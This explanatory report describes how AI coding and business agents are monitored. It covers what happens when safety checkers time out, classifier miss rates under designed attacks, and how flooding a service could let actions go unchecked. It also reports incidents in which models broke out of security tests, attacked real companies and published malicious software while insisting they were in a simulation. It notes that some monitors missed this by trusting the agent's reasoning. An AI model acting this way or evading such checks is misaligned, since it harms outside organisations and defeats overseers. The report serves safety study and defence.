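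Both companies' checkers still miss some dangerous actions. In OpenAI's tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions in which an overeager agent went too far. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past Anthropic's classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These rates come from deliberately difficult cases, so they are weak evidence of how often a checker fails in ordinary use.

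### When the checking service does not answer

The three companies document what their products do when no verdict arrives:

| Product | What is missing | What the product does |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | a verdict on an action | does not run the action |
| Claude Code | a verdict, because the conversation is too long to check | asks the user, or does not run the action if nobody is there to ask |
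| Claude Code | the final review of a subagent's work | delivers the report with a note to verify the work |
| Codex | a verdict on a request to leave the sandbox | does not run the action |
| Copilot Studio | a decision from the outside service within one second | runs the action, unless an administrator has chosen to block it |

When Anthropic's servers do the checking, Anthropic's rule is that Claude Code "denies the action rather than run it unreviewed". OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists several kinds of reviewer error that "fail closed", and adds that after a timeout "the action still does not run". Microsoft says it takes the opposite approach in Copilot Studio, where "the agent assumes approval and continues". According to its preview documentation, administrators can select "Block the query" instead.

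These defaults seem to reflect what the products are for. A coding agent can usually wait a few minutes, and it can keep reading files in the meantime. An agent chatting with a customer would seem broken if it stopped whenever a security service was slow. But Copilot Studio agents can also send emails and use company data, and an email that goes out unchecked can't be recalled.

A one-second limit could also remove the protection at busy times. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service can check 100 actions a second and 120 arrive. The backlog grows by 20 a second, so after five seconds a new request has to wait a full second. From then on, every action goes ahead before the service has checked it, even though the service is working at full speed. An attacker could cause this by flooding the service with harmless requests. The agents would keep acting without supervision, unlike the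 robotaxis that the San Francisco backlog left standing in the road.

Failing closed also needs a limit, because an agent may keep retrying. According to Anthropic, Claude Code waits before some retries and stops the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Both companies also distinguish a missing verdict from a refusal, because an agent might otherwise abandon a sensible plan over a network fault. OpenAI's software informs the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

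In all these cases, the agent is still running and only its checker has failed. A complete loss of connection is often less dangerous for these products, because the model that chooses the agent's actions usually runs on remote servers too. Without the model, the agent can't choose a next step, although a command that has already started may continue. Codex also keeps its sandbox, because the user's computer enforces it.

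### Logs and ways to stop an agent

Security staff also need to reconstruct what an agent has done. OpenAI (2026) says it keeps records of its own employees' use of Codex, including their requests, approval decisions, the results of actions, and network connections that the policy allowed or blocked. When security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI agent examines these records and sends its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was normal, a harmless mistake or something more serious. OpenAI does not say how long this takes. Copilot Studio similarly logs every exchange with the outside checker, which should help administrators find actions that went ahead without a verdict.

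A user can interrupt an agent, and both Codex and Claude Code step in after repeated refusals of its actions. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If no user is present, it refuses the action but lets the agent keep working.

An administrator can also turn off auto mode for a whole organisation, including in sessions that are already running. Before version 2.1.251, a running session kept auto mode until it ended, so turning it off in an emergency would have affected only new sessions.

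Telling an agent not to take an action is less dependable than setting a fixed rule that denies it. In Claude Code, if a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent must not send its code to a shared repository, a classifier blocks that action until the user lifts the instruction. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check to find the instruction, and Claude Code shortens long conversations. If the shortening removes the user's message, the classifier can no longer find the instruction. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule, which denies the action regardless of what the conversation contains.

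### Models that reached real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, and a September assessment by Anthropic adds a fourth.

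All four happened in security exercises built by one outside partner. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access on.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | recognised that the company was real and continued |
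| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| internal research model | broke into an unrelated company's system | eventually concluded that the system was real and stopped |
| early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | not yet studied in the same depth |

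In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September and now faults the models for biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task.

Several experiments led to this change. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack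 in most reruns. Opus 4.7, however, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

A monitor that relies on an agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. The security classifiers that Anthropic ships with a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and Anthropic's new live monitors also caught such behaviour reliably. Anthropic already knew what had happened when it ran these tests, so the results don't show how well the monitors would handle a new kind of incident.

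None of those safeguards was running during the exercises. Developers often turn them off to measure what a model can do, and then depend on the environment to contain it. Here, neither Anthropic nor its partner had confirmed that internet access was blocked, and nobody was watching the logs in real time. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an hourly check could have caught some of them early. But the malicious package was public for only about an hour, so an hourly check might have come too late to catch it.

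The records had contained evidence of the incidents for months. The earliest of the first three dated from April, and Anthropic found it in July, one day after starting to look. The fourth, from January, came to light in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows that investigators, like the monitors in the proofs, need a way to account for missing records as well as a way to judge the ones they have. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, but the list was incomplete and left out the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million records, using an initial filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to examine. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

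Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so closing accidental connections would not have prevented the incident.

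Ordinary users do not ask agents to attack computers, and Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in normal use. The Claude models also worked alone in every incident, so the incidents provide no evidence about coordination between agents. They are stronger evidence about containment, because a false statement about the environment and an unchecked network setting could occur in any kind of test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before taking such an action, the newer models always stated, correctly in this case, that their environment was simulated.

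### What the surveys cover

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on how to establish that AI agents are fit for use. The largest group, 105 papers, evaluates agents' behaviour. Only 14 mainly address whether an agent remains acceptable over time, as its memory, software and surroundings change. Runtime monitors should be most useful for this question, because a test before release cannot settle it.

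The papers on regulation mainly analyse the rules or build assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. An assurance case may assume that a monitor works, but someone still has to build the monitor and test what happens when it fails. Mirto and colleagues counted papers without grading their quality, and one reviewer chose which to include. About 80% of the papers date from 2025 or 2026, so the balance could change quickly.

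In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compared 16 published security frameworks with a list of 193 threats to teams of agents. They sorted the threats into nine categories, one of which is timing and monitoring, and found that no framework covered most of the threats in any category. The best framework's overall score of 65.3% seems to contradict this, probably because they scored each threat from 1 to 3 and reported the average as a share of 3. On that scale, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%.

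This is weaker evidence than the review because Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to generate the original list of threats, and one certified practitioner did the first check. The results do suggest that compliance with a general security framework does not prove that an operator's agent monitors are adequate.

### Oversight across companies

OpenAI and Anthropic own the monitors that watch their agents. An outside organisation harmed by one of these agents has no access to the monitors and may not know which company's agent it was. Proposals for oversight across companies are meant to fill this gap with agent identifiers, shared incident reports and a power to stop other companies' agents.

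An **agent identifier** would accompany an agent's requests and show who is responsible for the agent. In the 2026 incidents, the affected organisations could have used one to find out whom to contact. Anthropic had to find the incidents in its own records, and three days after it first sent notices, it still had not reached one of the three organisations. The identifier would need a digital signature, or an attacker could copy a reputable company's identifier. It would still help mainly with agents whose operators cooperate, because other operators could leave it out. A website could refuse agents without an identifier, but an agent might pass itself off as a person.

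The main objection is privacy. If a personal assistant showed the same identifier to every shop, clinic and bank, those organizations could combine their records and track its owner. Changing the identifier for each task would prevent this, but a registry would need to be able to trace the assistant after an incident. The registry would then hold the information that the changing identifiers were meant to hide.

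When a Copilot Studio agent asks an outside company's monitoring service to check an action, it sends the user's identity, recent messages, the results of earlier actions and the details of the planned one. Microsoft warns that the service may store this data in another region, and customers cannot choose to send less.

The evidence is clearest for shared incident reports. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had published a report of its own incident, and it found cases that had gone unnoticed since April. A company that relied on its own alarms might never have looked. Anthropic's judgement changed between July and September, which shows that an early report can be wrong about the cause, so a reporting system should allow for corrections.

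Releasing full records can expose victims, so Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts. Its agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is a possible compromise. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. But the agreement is voluntary and covers only one developer.

**Stopping an agent mid-task** is the most powerful of the three measures and the easiest to misuse. If one body could halt every company's agents, it could contain a dangerous fault faster than dozens of operators acting separately. It could also shut down a business by mistake, or under pressure from a government or a competitor. After the Wuhan outage, China froze new robotaxi permits, including for companies whose fleets had run normally. Stopping agents already at work would have more immediate effects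 and would leave some tasks half-finished.

A common stopping service would also be a single point of failure. An attacker who took control of it could halt all the agents at once, or prevent anyone from halting them. A registry of identifiers has the same weakness if suppliers reject every agent they can't look up, since an outage at the registry would stop agents that had done nothing wrong. Splitting these powers among several organisations would reduce the danger, but they would need a way to act together quickly when the links between them fail.

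### Official requirements

Medical devices are one area where binding rules already apply. Mirto and colleagues explain that the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and keep documentation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on how manufacturers can plan changes to AI-enabled devices in advance. Its guidance on managing the software in these devices over their lifetime is still a non-binding draft.

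These documents call for manufacturers to collect evidence over a device's lifetime, keep it traceable and control changes. Such records would help an investigator after a failure, but they do not determine whether an agent should stop, continue or ask someone when its monitor is unavailable. China's safety standard for automated driving comes closer to addressing that question, since its draft covered the loss of remote help. However, the standard does not take effect until July 2027 and applies to cars rather than software agents.
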